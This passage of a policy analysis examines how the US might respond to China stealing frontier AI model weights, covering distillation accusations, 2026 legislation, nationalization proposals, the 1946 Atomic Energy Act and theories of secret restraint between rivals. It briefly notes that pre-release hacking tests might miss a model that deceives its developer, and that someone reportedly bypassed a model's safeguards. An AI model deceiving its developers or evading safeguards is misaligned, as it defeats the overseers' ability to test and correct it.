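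The findings matter for stolen weights because a researcher who leaves an American laboratory for a Chinese one brings know-how that a stolen model doesn't provide. The United States made the mistake of expelling the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen in 1955 after accusing him of communist ties, and he went on to lead China's missile program.

### From the DeepSeek shock to the task force

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best at an apparently low cost. Politicians reacted first to the competition and to the risk that Beijing would see users' data. Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning AI trade with China in both directions, and members of the House proposed keeping DeepSeek off government devices. Claims of theft soon followed, and by April a House committee had concluded that DeepSeek had very likely distilled OpenAI's models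 (Mahmood 2026, *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*).

Congress enacted little in 2025 that dealt with theft. The main exception was a clause in the defense law for 2026 that required the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI. Mahmood points out that the clause has no deadline for implementation and covers only direct military contractors.

Theft became the main theme in April 2026. The White House science office issued a memo on distillation, which Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called the first major US response to AI companies' complaints. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had voted 43–0 for the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would identify and publicly name companies that distill American models without permission. A group of officials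 would then vote on restricting exports to them, and the president could freeze their assets. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes these provisions and argues that they should go further.

The bill's supporters linked it to both theft and the AI race. Cosponsor John Moolenaar said China was trying to steal models because it was behind (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*). The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) backed the bill as a way to close a loophole, since a company that copies a model's abilities needs fewer of the chips the US restricts.

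Other measures had looser links to theft or none:

| Measure | Status | Did its backers link it to theft? |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act, on chip exports | Passed by a House committee, January 2026 | No, they cited Chinese military use and spying |
| White House memo on distillation | In effect since April | Yes, to distillation |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Passed by a House committee, April | Yes, to distillation |
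| Executive order on AI innovation and security | In effect since June | Partly, in its statement of policy |
| National security memorandum NSPM-11 | In effect since June | Yes, in the part on securing AI companies |
| Ban on enlisting nationals of China and three other states | Passed by the House in the 2027 defense bill | To espionage in general, not AI |
| Federal AI task force | Announced in October | No |
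| Federal guidance on stopping distillation | Proposed in October | Yes, to distillation |

The AI Overwatch Act, a bill on chip sales, is the clearest case of a measure that looks like a response to theft but wasn't presented as one. It passed in committee a month before Anthropic and OpenAI made their distillation accusations. At the time, its author, Brian Mast, objected to selling advanced chips to companies that he said served China's military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act*, 2026).

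Trump said his AI task force would coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests. He announced it days after AI executives had signed a voluntary agreement to police themselves, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The choice of an intelligence chief to lead it suggests that the White House sees AI partly as a security matter, but the announcement did not mention theft. By contrast, a sponsor of the October bill on federal guidance said that distillation rewards stealing over innovation (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

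On hiring, the government has mostly offered help. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told defense and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure their AI. These can include help vetting staff, shared intelligence about threats and better protection for data centers. The enlistment ban is compulsory, but it concerns soldiers. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists it among dozens of amendments that members adopted together by voice vote. The House passed the defense bill in July, and in mid-October *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared its text with a Senate committee's version.

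The administration has also held back from restricting Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It had earlier considered export restrictions on Chinese labs because of the risks of such models, but by July it was defending open models, as Axios reported. Many American companies use the Chinese models because they are cheap, so a ban would face domestic opposition. IAPS proposes a narrower rule barring federal agencies from using models made by companies from China and other countries of concern, with exceptions for research and national security.

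Officials have described copying models through distillation as a national security threat, and a committee has accepted this with no dissenting votes. But few exceptional measures have followed, and the measures in effect are largely voluntary. A theft of weights might change that. Distillation leaves American companies free to keep selling their models, and many people regard it as a breach of contract. A break-in by a foreign intelligence service would be much harder to describe that way.

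### Is the alarm warranted?

Yusuf Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. He wants Congress to require minimum security standards for every American AI developer, whether or not it works for the military. His most persuasive argument is that companies will spend too little on security because much of the harm from China stealing their models would fall on the rest of the United States. This argument holds even if theft is rare, and it is consistent with the leading developers' admission that they can't yet keep out a determined state.

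He also wants to protect employees who report security holes, because staff have said their companies discouraged them from warning outsiders. He proposes a formal intelligence estimate of how much China gains from each kind of theft. A credible estimate could prevent some of the overreaction to exaggerated reports of a theft.

Mahmood's evidence about how much China has already taken is weaker. His testimony to Congress, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026), says that insiders believe states regularly steal frontier weights, but this rests on one report's interviews with unnamed employees. He also argues that Chinese models have stayed a steady few months behind because their makers wait for each American release and copy it. But we would also expect a steady lag if Chinese companies had fewer chips and learned from published research. Toner's more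 modest view of what distillation contributes seems safer.

The argument about insiders needs the most caution. Mahmood cites a 2022 estimate that about 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions earned their first degrees in China, and notes that Chinese law obliges citizens to assist state intelligence. He concludes that these researchers have little choice but to comply. The law gives Beijing a way to pressure them, particularly through relatives in China, but it doesn't show how many people comply. If companies treated all these researchers as suspects, they could repeat the China Initiative's effects in the industry where those effects would hurt the United States most. Checking everyone with access to the weights, whatever their nationality, would address the same danger and also catch people who sell secrets for money.

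An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai presents the distillation charge as a pretext for new technology controls, driven by American unease about Chinese open models. The timing of the chip bill gives this view some support, since American politicians wanted tighter controls before the accusations, but that doesn't mean the accusations are false.

Some supporters of the theft bill worry about its scope. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) objects that the bill's definition of model extraction depends too heavily on violations of terms of service. Because AI companies write those terms, a developer could forbid some ordinary use by a competitor and, if the competitor was Chinese, help turn a commercial dispute into grounds for sanctions.

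### What the measures would do to the race

Better security and tighter chip controls could make the race less intense by lengthening the American lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that prompt action on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It warns that in a close race, developers would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but the race models broadly support it.

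However, even if China were two years behind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be within months of each other and have reasons to hurry. They could use the extra time for safety only if they all agreed to or the government made them. So far the government has mostly asked for speed. Trump tells military and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models "without delay" in the same memorandum that offers companies help with security.

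Fear of China has already weakened at least one safety measure. In May 2026 Trump put off signing an executive order that would have given the government 90 days to examine powerful models before release, because he worried the wait would disadvantage American companies. The version he signed in June has a voluntary 30-day window, according to SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing*. His worry was about competition in general, not theft, but news that China had an American model would have strengthened it.

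Security fears can also slow a release. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that in the same month, officials were still debating how Anthropic should release its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, despite excitement over a new Chinese model that seemed to match some American ones. The June order also set up classified tests of how well new models can hack. Although the administration disliked regulating AI, it accepted testing once the concern was cyberattacks. But the tests are narrow and might not detect a model that deceives its developer.

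After a theft of weights, Congress would probably turn to existing proposals, as it did in 1999. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would be a likely choice, given its name and unanimous committee support, but it targets companies that query American models and would do little to stop a spy from copying a file. Mandatory security standards would help more, but they would face more opposition than sanctions on foreigners because they would cost developers money and slow their work.

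A president could act faster than Congress. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides only that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licenses for AI models. It does not bar them, as several reports said it did, so Trump or a successor could look for that authority in other laws. After a publicized theft, companies would find it harder to argue that the government should not decide who may train or release the most capable models.

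## Calls to nationalize AI after a revealed theft

Some Americans already want the government to take over the leading AI companies, mostly because of concerns about jobs, wealth and the power of the companies' owners. News that China had stolen a frontier model would also give them a national security argument. Although a theft is a much better reason to make the companies guard their models more closely than to buy or seize the companies, people angry about it may support a takeover anyway.

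### From security rules to ownership

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats formal seizure as the extreme end of a range of government control. It argues that it is more useful to ask who holds a model, who can use it and who decides when to release it. A government can control all three without owning any shares, and it could own half of a company without having a say in how the company protects its servers.

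| Degree of control | What the government decides | Would a theft be a reason for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Security requirements in contracts | How its suppliers guard their models | Yes, though only suppliers have to comply |
| Officials inside the company | Who has access to the weights, and how staff respond to an intrusion | Yes |
| Licensing | Who may train or release a powerful model | Partly, if the license depends on good security |
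| Forced merger of projects | How many groups work at the frontier | Partly, because there would be fewer sites to guard |
| A state-run project | What researchers build, where and how fast | Partly, because the state could impose military secrecy |
| Outright ownership | Who appoints the directors and gets the profits | Hardly, since a new owner doesn't make a file harder to copy |

The United States has already tried milder forms of control than nationalization. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense, to make developers share safety-test results. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a blog post by jhallard, recounts how the Pentagon threatened in February 2026 to use the same law to make Anthropic change its terms of service, and then designated the company a supply chain risk. By June the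 government had temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because officials believed someone had found a way around its safeguards. According to the Cairo Review, this episode mattered mostly because it showed that nobody had settled who has the authority to hold back a model.

Publicity matters more for the stronger forms of control. A government can tighten its contracts and place officials inside a company without telling voters why, as the White House does in *AI 2027*. It could hardly merge or buy the leading companies without explaining why to Congress, the courts and the shareholders. Revealing a theft would therefore be most helpful for mergers and buyouts, although the theft does less to justify them than it does to justify the weaker controls.

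### What the 1946 spy scandal changed

In August 1946 the United States gave its government a monopoly on making bomb material. The monopoly was already planned when Americans learned, six months earlier, of a Soviet spy ring that had sought atomic secrets, so the case is weak evidence that revealing a theft leads to nationalization.

The scandal began on September 5, 1945, when Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with more than 100 documents. They exposed spies in Canada, the United States and Britain, including the British nuclear scientist Alan Nunn May. According to Molinaro (2017), *How the Cold War Began ... with British Help*, Canada's prime minister, Mackenzie King, wanted to handle the matter quietly to avoid spoiling upcoming talks with the Soviets on nuclear arms control. King discussed it with President Truman on October 1. The public heard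 nothing until February 3, 1946, when the American columnist Drew Pearson broadcast the story.

By then the monopoly already had powerful backers. The Evening Post's *Use of Atomic Energy* (1945) shows that within days of Gouzenko's defection, Senator Brien McMahon had introduced a bill to put atomic energy under federal control and ban private exploitation. Congress then considered a different bill that the Army had helped write, but turned against it because it gave the military too much power, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. McMahon introduced a new bill in December. On February 2, the day before Pearson's broadcast, the White House released a letter in which Truman told McMahon that the government must be the "exclusive owner and producer of fissionable materials", meaning the uranium and plutonium that bombs need (Truman Library, 1946).

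There was also little private industry to take over. The government had built the bomb and already controlled the plants, so the field was in practice nationalized, as Wellerstein (2013) points out in *Liminal 1946*.

The spy news had much more effect on secrecy. McMahon's December bill would have restricted only "related technical information" and left basic nuclear research free, according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, opposed the bill partly because he thought its security provisions were weak and it gave the military too small a role, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The news of the spy ring helped his case. On February 18 the Pittsburgh Press reported that Army officers were complaining about the lack of legal protection for atomic secrets (reproduced in *Canada espionage case (2-15-46)*).

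In April the Senate committee rewrote the bill to create a category of secrets called "restricted data" and add a Military Liaison Committee to advise the new civilian commission. Groves had persuaded Senator Arthur Vandenberg to propose such a board, according to the Nuclear Museum. In June the House added FBI investigations of everyone with access to restricted data and penalties up to death for betraying it.

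Truman signed the result, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, on August 1. It made the new commission, the AEC, the owner of all fissionable material in the country and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Private owners were entitled to compensation. The AEC could still hire companies to run its plants, and uranium ore could stay in private hands, though selling it after mining generally required a license. The law also abolished patents on making bomb material and atomic weapons. Any idea about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power was secret "restricted data" from the moment someone had it, and stayed secret unless the AEC decided that publishing it was safe.

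Wellerstein says the spy scare led McMahon and others to change their position on secrecy. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* attributes less of this change to the scare, because Congress already worried that the Espionage Act of 1917 didn't protect atomic secrets well enough. Relations with the Soviet Union were also getting worse that spring, and the scientists who had fought for openness were tiring.

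Truman's letter is the best evidence that publicity made a difference. When he wrote it, he had known privately about the spy ring for four months, yet he still asked for an all-civilian commission and for "genuine freedom to conduct independent research". The stricter rules, which he had not asked for, came from Congress after the story broke.

The reaction was also out of proportion to the loss. Officials generally agreed that the leaks posed little threat, although the British worried about Nunn May. Groves was not very concerned either, since he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered important. Wellerstein nonetheless says that Groves leaked the story and that this greatly damaged the campaign against secrecy. Molinaro thinks the British government was probably responsible, while Legion Magazine suspects the FBI or someone in London. If Wellerstein is right, an official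 who wanted a stricter law exposed a minor theft and got much of what he wanted. Officials who want more control over AI companies would have the same incentive to leak news of a theft of weights.

### How the United States cut off Britain

British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb, and Britain expected to keep sharing in the results. The 1946 law forbade exchanging information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also barred the AEC from giving fissionable material to any foreign government.

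Espionage was not the main cause of this break. *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an extract from Truman's memoirs, recounts Prime Minister Clement Attlee's complaint that the United States had told Britain when the war ended that it would stop sharing information until the two countries made new arrangements. The joint committee that handled these questions deadlocked on April 15, 1946. Five days later Truman told Attlee that helping Britain build an atomic plant would be "exceedingly unwise", because the two countries and Canada had just asked the United Nations to take control of atomic energy. By the time Attlee replied in June, Truman felt he could not promise anything until Congress had acted.

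The news that one of the spies was a British scientist can't have helped Britain's case, but Truman's letter gave other reasons for his refusal. The law then made that refusal much harder to reverse. The two countries resumed some exchanges in 1948, and Hewlett and Duncan describe how talks on fuller cooperation failed in 1950 after the Fuchs case. Britain built its own bomb anyway and tested it in 1952.

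A similar secrecy law for AI could cut off allies who now help test American models. Those allies would then have to rely on American assurances or develop more of their own technology. Nationalizing the companies wouldn't require such a law, but in 1946 the spy scandal strengthened secrecy more than any other part of the package.

### Who wants a government takeover?

The best-known argument for a government AI project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, he predicted that by 2026 or 2027 officials would be asking whether the country needed one. He thought no private company could keep its weights from Chinese spies, and that none should be in charge of superintelligence. He imagined the companies joining more or less voluntarily, in an arrangement like the one the Pentagon has with the companies that build its aircraft,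 and did not expect the government to seize them.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to develop AGI. Despite the comparison, the commission proposed giving private companies long-term contracts and priority access to supplies. The program's stated purpose was to win a race with China.

Espionage is more central to *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025). He says that developers operate like ordinary technology companies, but that the government should treat them as strategic national assets. For the riskiest models, he wants data centers that the government audits, security clearances for staff, and a classification system that makes the models and the methods for building them state secrets. Less risky models would face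 lighter rules or none. A revealed theft would strongly support this plan, but Arnold thinks a full Manhattan Project may not be necessary.

The 2026 proposals had different motives:

- In June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax that would transfer half the stock of the largest AI companies to a public fund. He wanted ordinary Americans to share in the wealth and have a vote on how the companies behave.
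- Days later Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and called making the public a partner "a beautiful thing". His administration already held stakes in roughly 20 companies, by the Cato Institute's estimate.
- In August *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposed turning the companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially.
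- On October 30 the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argued that oligarchs can't be left in charge of a weapon of mass destruction. He clarified three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), that he wanted the government to expropriate the owners and not rescue them.

None of these proposals was a response to stolen weights. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) links the June proposals to worries about jobs, wealth and the power of a few technologists. It also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had privately suggested a government stake to officials well before Sanders made his proposal public. Some companies might welcome the government as a shareholder, particularly if they were losing money.

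A theft could unite people who want government control of AI for different reasons, but they would disagree about how to use that control. Sanders wants the public to have influence over the companies, while officials worried about spies would want fewer people to know what the companies are doing. A secret government project could satisfy those officials and leave the public with less influence than it has now.

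### The case against

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned in response to Sanders that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could leave Americans under a Chinese-style system of social control. This is a serious objection to a single state project, because whoever ran it would have powerful AI and no domestic competitor. Private ownership leaves several companies and a government able to check one another, though a few executives can also hold too much power.

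Adam Thierer is skeptical for a different reason. He says in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for sweeping political control. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accuses Republicans who once called Democrats socialists of now supporting government stakes in private companies. Neither argument addresses the possibility that a company can't protect its model from a foreign state.

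Licensing could give the government much of the control it wants without a takeover. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* proposes licensing training runs above a certain size and letting regulators pause the release of dangerous models. It appeared in April 2026, after Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking abilities and unauthorized users had reportedly gained access to it. That access was a security failure, but much less serious than a theft of the weights would be. Pausing a model's release would not stop a spy from stealing it beforehand, so after a theft the government would need to make security a condition of the training license.

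A government that seizes a company's computers and weights could also drive away the people who know how to build the models. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalized laboratory in China could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to computing power. The risk may be greater in the United States, where researchers can quit more easily and some joined their companies because they trusted the founders' views on safety.

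### Would a single project slow the race?

Merging the leading companies would end the competition between them. In some of the race models, risk increases with the number of competitors. The managers of a single project could also delay an AI system for safety tests without worrying that another American company would pass them.

The people running a merged national project would still have to worry about China, particularly just after a theft had narrowed the US lead. The Atomic Energy Commission had no American competitor in 1950, and Truman still sped up work on the hydrogen bomb. A merged project would also have all the companies' chips and researchers, so it could move faster than any one of them. The president would decide whether to use the project's lead for safety, and would have just taken over the industry because China was catching up.

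A government monopoly doesn't always prevent domestic competition either. In 1952 the AEC opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, after Edward Teller and others argued that Los Alamos needed a rival.

The argument that a state project would be more secure is stronger, but the historical evidence for it is mixed. The government could vet staff, isolate the computers and stop selling access to the model. The Manhattan Project took many similar precautions, yet Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall still spied on it from inside Los Alamos. If all the best work were in one place, one successful spy could take all of it. Government networks are also not safe by default, as this week's reports of breaches at the CIA and FBI illustrate.

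Strict secrecy can also slow research. The physicist Leo Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that keeping scientists from learning about one another's work had badly delayed the bomb. He believed the United States could otherwise have had it before the invasion of Europe. Szilard was arguing against military control, so he had a reason to emphasize the delay, but he had also been among the first to urge physicists to keep their findings secret. If secrecy delayed AI research in the same way, it would slow the race a little, but a government that had taken over the companies to stay ahead of China would be tempted to relax the secrecy rules.

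A takeover would do little to protect the next model. Arnold notes that secure data centers take years to build, while AI models advance in months. For at least the first year, a nationalized project would probably use the same buildings and many of the same systems that the thief had already got into.

### How Beijing might read it

According to the Cairo Review, the biggest danger is that the United States and China each mistake the other's tighter oversight for militarization. It reports that Chinese analysts already see Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington won't let a company's values limit the US military. American analysts often assume that Chinese AI companies are effectively nationalized, but the Cairo Review found no evidence that they are deeply involved in China's military industry.

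If Washington merged its AI companies into a state project, Beijing would have more reason to do the same. The Cairo Review predicts that China will prefer to steer its companies through licenses, government contracts and access to computing power. But it lists several conditions that could lead to harsher measures, and says the most important may be evidence that American laboratories had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private companies. An American takeover could look like such evidence, even if Washington's motive was to prevent another theft.

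The signal would be weaker if Chinese leaders already regard American developers as part of the US military effort. Leaders who had ordered the theft of a frontier model presumably thought it had strategic value before any takeover. The Soviet case can't be used to measure the effect, because the Soviet Union was already secretly working on its bomb when Congress passed the 1946 law.

Other countries might respond more than China would. The Cairo Review argues that as Washington gains control over who can use American models, foreign governments and companies have more reason to choose Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can take away from them. This would suit China's strategy of getting its AI widely used.

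A state project could make an agreement with China easier in one respect. A president who controlled all frontier development could promise to slow it down, whereas today he would first have to persuade or compel several companies. But China would want to check that he was keeping the promise, and a secrecy law like the 1946 one could prevent that. Such a law could even stop American officials from sharing the model-testing methods that Bessent wants to discuss in the new AI dialogue.

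## Silence between rival states as a limit on escalation

Much of the pressure to retaliate, speed up AI development or take over the AI companies would come from people who first heard of the theft in the news. A government could avoid some of that pressure by keeping the theft secret, and the thief would rarely want it known either. Rival states have kept each other's secrets before. During the Korean War, American and Soviet pilots fought each other for more than two years, and neither government told its public.

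Austin Carson, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argues that silence between rival states helps keep small wars from becoming large ones. A theft of weights meets only some of his conditions, so his theory supports secrecy less strongly here than in the Korean War.

### How shared silence can limit a war

Carson's theory is about major powers that secretly join someone else's war. It has four steps:

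1. A major power secretly sends forces or weapons to a local war.
2. Its rival finds out. According to Carson, in *Secret Wars*, other major powers almost always detect such interventions.
3. Both governments want to avoid a much larger war but fear losing control. Politicians and voters may demand retaliation, and each government may misjudge how far the other intends to go.
4. The rival therefore keeps quiet too. With no public outcry, both governments can hold back, and each can see from the other's efforts at concealment that it wants the war to stay limited.

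In *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), Carson calls this "tacit collusion", meaning cooperation that the rivals never explicitly agree on. He borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's image of a theater, in which the rivals can see each other backstage but the audience can't. In his review of *Secret Wars*, Shulsky (2019) points out that the rivals still bargain and pursue their own interests while they cooperate.

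Silence can help limit escalation even after the press reports the story. Carson calls an intervention that everyone knows about but no government admits an "open secret". By refusing to admit it, a government still signals that it doesn't want a wider war.

Carson tested the theory on 16 interventions in the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. According to a review in Goddard's (2020) *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, it correctly explained both the outcome and the reasons for it in 12 of them. In the same roundtable, three political scientists question the theory and Carson replies. One of them, Dan Reiter, warns that records of secret operations are patchy because governments often hid or destroyed the evidence.

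The theory covers only sustained covert campaigns in a war that could plausibly grow. Carson says in an interview (E-International Relations, *Austin Carson*, 2019) that secrecy about peacetime covert action usually has other causes. Stealing weights in peacetime therefore falls outside the theory, but Carson sees a similar restraint in ordinary spying. He told a University of Chicago podcast (2020) that counterintelligence agencies keep track of foreign spies but often leave them in place, because a government that exposes the other side's spies can expect to lose its own. The United States would face the same risk if it had sources inside Chinese AI laboratories.

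### Soviet pilots over Korea

The Soviet Union sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people to the air war in Korea, including pilots and anti-aircraft crews. They took part in every major air battle from late 1950 to the spring of 1953.

Moscow disguised its pilots. They wore Chinese uniforms, used Chinese pseudonyms and were ordered to speak Chinese on the radio, though few did, according to a Washington Times (2003) review of Xiaoming Zhang's history of the air war. Zhang says their aircraft had North Korean markings, while another historian, Kathryn Weathersby, says the markings were Chinese. The pilots also had to stay in the far north, away from the sea and UN lines, so that the enemy could not capture anyone who was shot down.

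Weathersby says in American RadioWorks' *Avoiding World War III* that the disguise didn't fool the Americans, who could hear the pilots speaking Russian and knew that China had no trained fighter pilots of its own. In July 1952 the CIA (1952) reported that Soviet pilots had flown about three-quarters of the MiG-15 jets that fought over North Korea from March through May, and Chinese pilots about a tenth. It based this on intercepted messages from the ground controllers who directed the fighters.

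That month, American intelligence agencies wrote in an estimate that a "de facto air war" existed between the UN and the Soviet Union (State Department, *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea*). Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, finds the same phrase in earlier memos from late 1951 and early 1952.

The agencies also thought Moscow almost certainly believed it could send more aircraft, using the same methods, without serious risk of a wider conflict. But they doubted that Moscow thought it could send Soviet crews over UN-held territory without "grave risk of global war". The Americans could check whether the Soviets were respecting this limit by watching where the MiGs flew.

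According to Weathersby, Truman went along with the fiction that the Soviet pilots were Chinese to avoid a public outcry for war with the Soviet Union. In November 1953, four months after the armistice, officials handling the testimony of returned American prisoners were still trying to avoid unfavorable publicity about the Soviet role. Some of the prisoners had watched Soviet pilots take off from a nearby airfield.

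Washington also had reasons to keep quiet that were unrelated to escalation. If it had published the 1952 figures, Soviet controllers would have learned that Americans were listening to them. The United States also had no captured Soviet pilot to show as proof, so Moscow could have denied everything.

### Did the silence keep the war small?

Silence probably helped limit the Korean War, but we can't conclude from this case that disclosure would have led to a world war. China fought openly, with about 680,000 troops in Korea by July 1952. Americans knew that a major communist power was killing their soldiers, yet Truman was able to resist demands for escalation and refused to extend the war to Chinese territory.

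Two clashes with Soviet forces also became public in 1950 without leading to war. In September, American fighters shot down a Soviet bomber, and the United States announced it. In October, American pilots mistakenly attacked an air base inside the Soviet Union, and Washington apologized and offered compensation. But these were single incidents that both governments could treat as accidents. They would have found it much harder to explain away a Soviet air campaign that had been killing Americans for months.

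The arrangement also depended on Soviet restraint. Carson suggests that if Soviet pilots had begun attacking American troops behind the front lines, Washington might have exposed the Soviet role to win support for acting against Moscow.

### When governments expose rule-breaking

Carson and the Columbia University political scientist Allison Carnegie have studied when a government should publicize another state's violation of international rules. They argue that exposure can weaken the rules in two ways. Other states may conclude that cheating is common and that they would be foolish to comply, and they may feel more threatened by the violator and arm themselves in response.

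Their main example is nuclear weapons. American leaders have long avoided exposing Israel's nuclear program, partly for fear that other states would start their own. Carson told E-International Relations that the harm from exposure depends largely on whether the violation can be undone. A state under pressure can dismantle an unfinished reactor, but a state that stole a model can't prove it kept no copies.

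One argument for silence about stolen weights is that an announcement might persuade other countries that they need to steal a model too. For now, however, an announcement would undermine few rules, because the United States and China haven't agreed to limit AI development.

Carnegie and Carson also study "disclosure dilemmas," in which a government has proof of a violation but may hold it back because the proof would reveal how its spies work. The government can instead show the evidence privately to an international body that can keep secrets. Governments share intelligence this way with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A similar body for AI could judge an accusation of theft without a public dispute, but only if China accepted it as impartial.

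Attackers also have to decide whether to admit what they did. In *Rethinking Secrecy in Cyberspace*, Michael Poznansky and Evan Perkoski (2018) argue that states are most likely to claim an attack when they want to coerce an opponent, and that they then usually do so privately. Non-state groups more often claim attacks publicly, to show off their abilities and attract recruits. A state that steals weights wants the model and isn't trying to coerce anyone, so it has little reason to claim the theft. A victim that secretly retaliates wants to influence the thief, so it has good reason to tell the thief who retaliated and why.

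### Does the thief know that the victim has noticed?

In Korea, each government had good reason to think the other knew what was happening. A state that steals weights, however, may not know whether the victim has noticed.

A victim's silence can signal restraint only if the thief knows the theft was detected. Otherwise the thief will probably assume the victim hasn't noticed, and may break in again the same way. Silence then gives the victim a chance to watch the thief and learn what else it is after, but it does not reassure or warn Beijing.

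To benefit from the kind of understanding Carson describes, the victim would therefore have to tell the thief privately. But a warned thief can look for the source of the leak and move the copy somewhere harder to find. The message must also reach someone able to change the policy. If a Chinese intelligence service had acted without telling the country's leaders much about it, a complaint to that service might never reach them.

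### Private protests and secret retaliation

In a private protest, American officials could tell Beijing which model it had taken and roughly when, what they expected Beijing to do, and how they would respond to another attempt. The usual objection is that private threats aren't credible, because a leader who makes one faces no audience costs for failing to carry it out. Shuhei Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) partly answers this objection. In its model, a private threat is less credible than a public one but can be just as effective, because the other side can give in without being humiliated at home.

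The United States could make its protest more credible by accepting some loss. It could cancel a meeting it wanted, or tighten chip controls without publicly linking them to the theft. It could also retaliate secretly. Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo have studied how covert action can show resolve and harm a rival. Carson also found that American officials discussed covertly harassing North Vietnam during the Vietnam War. They wanted its government to notice the harassment and fear worse to come.

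Carson reads the confrontations between the United States and Iran around 2019 similarly. When one side responded covertly, the other tended to think it wanted to de-escalate, whereas an open response seemed to invite further conflict. That may hold for a cyberattack on a missile unit, but assuming the same for sabotage of an AI data center is riskier.

If an American cyberattack ruined a Chinese training run, engineers might blame a hardware fault and not realize it was retaliation. If Washington privately claimed the attack, Chinese leaders would still have to guess whether it was a single punishment or the start of a campaign to cripple their AI industry. The intruders might be able to do much more damage, and Chinese leaders couldn't be sure what else they had left behind.

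The air war in Korea had a geographical limit that both sides could observe. The nearest equivalent after a theft might be to disrupt only the machines running the stolen model. But the victim may not know where they are, and the thief couldn't easily tell that the victim meant to spare everything else. A protest is much less likely to be misunderstood than sabotage, so it makes sense to protest first.

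### Can both sides keep the secret?

Two governments and their armed forces held most of the evidence about the Soviet pilots, whereas a company would hold much of the evidence about stolen weights, and outside security firms or competing developers might find some of it. Winter-Levy notes that private investigators now uncover many operations that only governments could once detect. One such group, Bellingcat, apparently identified the Russian agents who poisoned a former spy in Britain.

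Silence also requires others to cooperate. Jessica Weeks points out in Goddard's roundtable that, in Carson's account, a state is more likely to keep quiet when others do too. If an allied intelligence service or a rival AI company revealed the theft, Washington would gain little by continuing to hide it.

China controls its press more tightly, but a Chinese company could reveal the theft by using the stolen model too openly. Beijing would therefore have to restrain its companies to keep the secret, and could lose some of the theft's commercial benefit.

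If the story got out, the two governments could still treat it as an open secret. The United States did something close to this after the 2015 theft of federal personnel records, when senior officials hinted that China was responsible but the government made no formal accusation. Treating a theft of weights this way would put less pressure on China to respond officially, though American voters and legislators could still draw their own conclusions.

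### Fear of war and fear of losing the race

In the Korean War, both governments wanted to avoid a third world war. It is less clear what the United States and China would both fear after a theft. Both would probably like to preserve the trade truce, and China would particularly want to avoid tighter chip controls. Those are good reasons to keep quiet, but weaker ones than the fear of nuclear war.

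In the roundtable, John Schuessler raises a further problem with Carson's theory, which he thinks works best for wars that major powers care about but could accept losing. If the stakes are high enough, a government may prefer even a large war to defeat, so he wouldn't expect the same restraint in a conflict over Taiwan.

How well the theory fits stolen weights therefore depends on how much officials think the model would help China. If they expect it to give China a few extra months near the frontier, they can probably be patient. But some officials may believe it could help China reach superintelligence first, and they would want a forceful response even if the public did not demand one.

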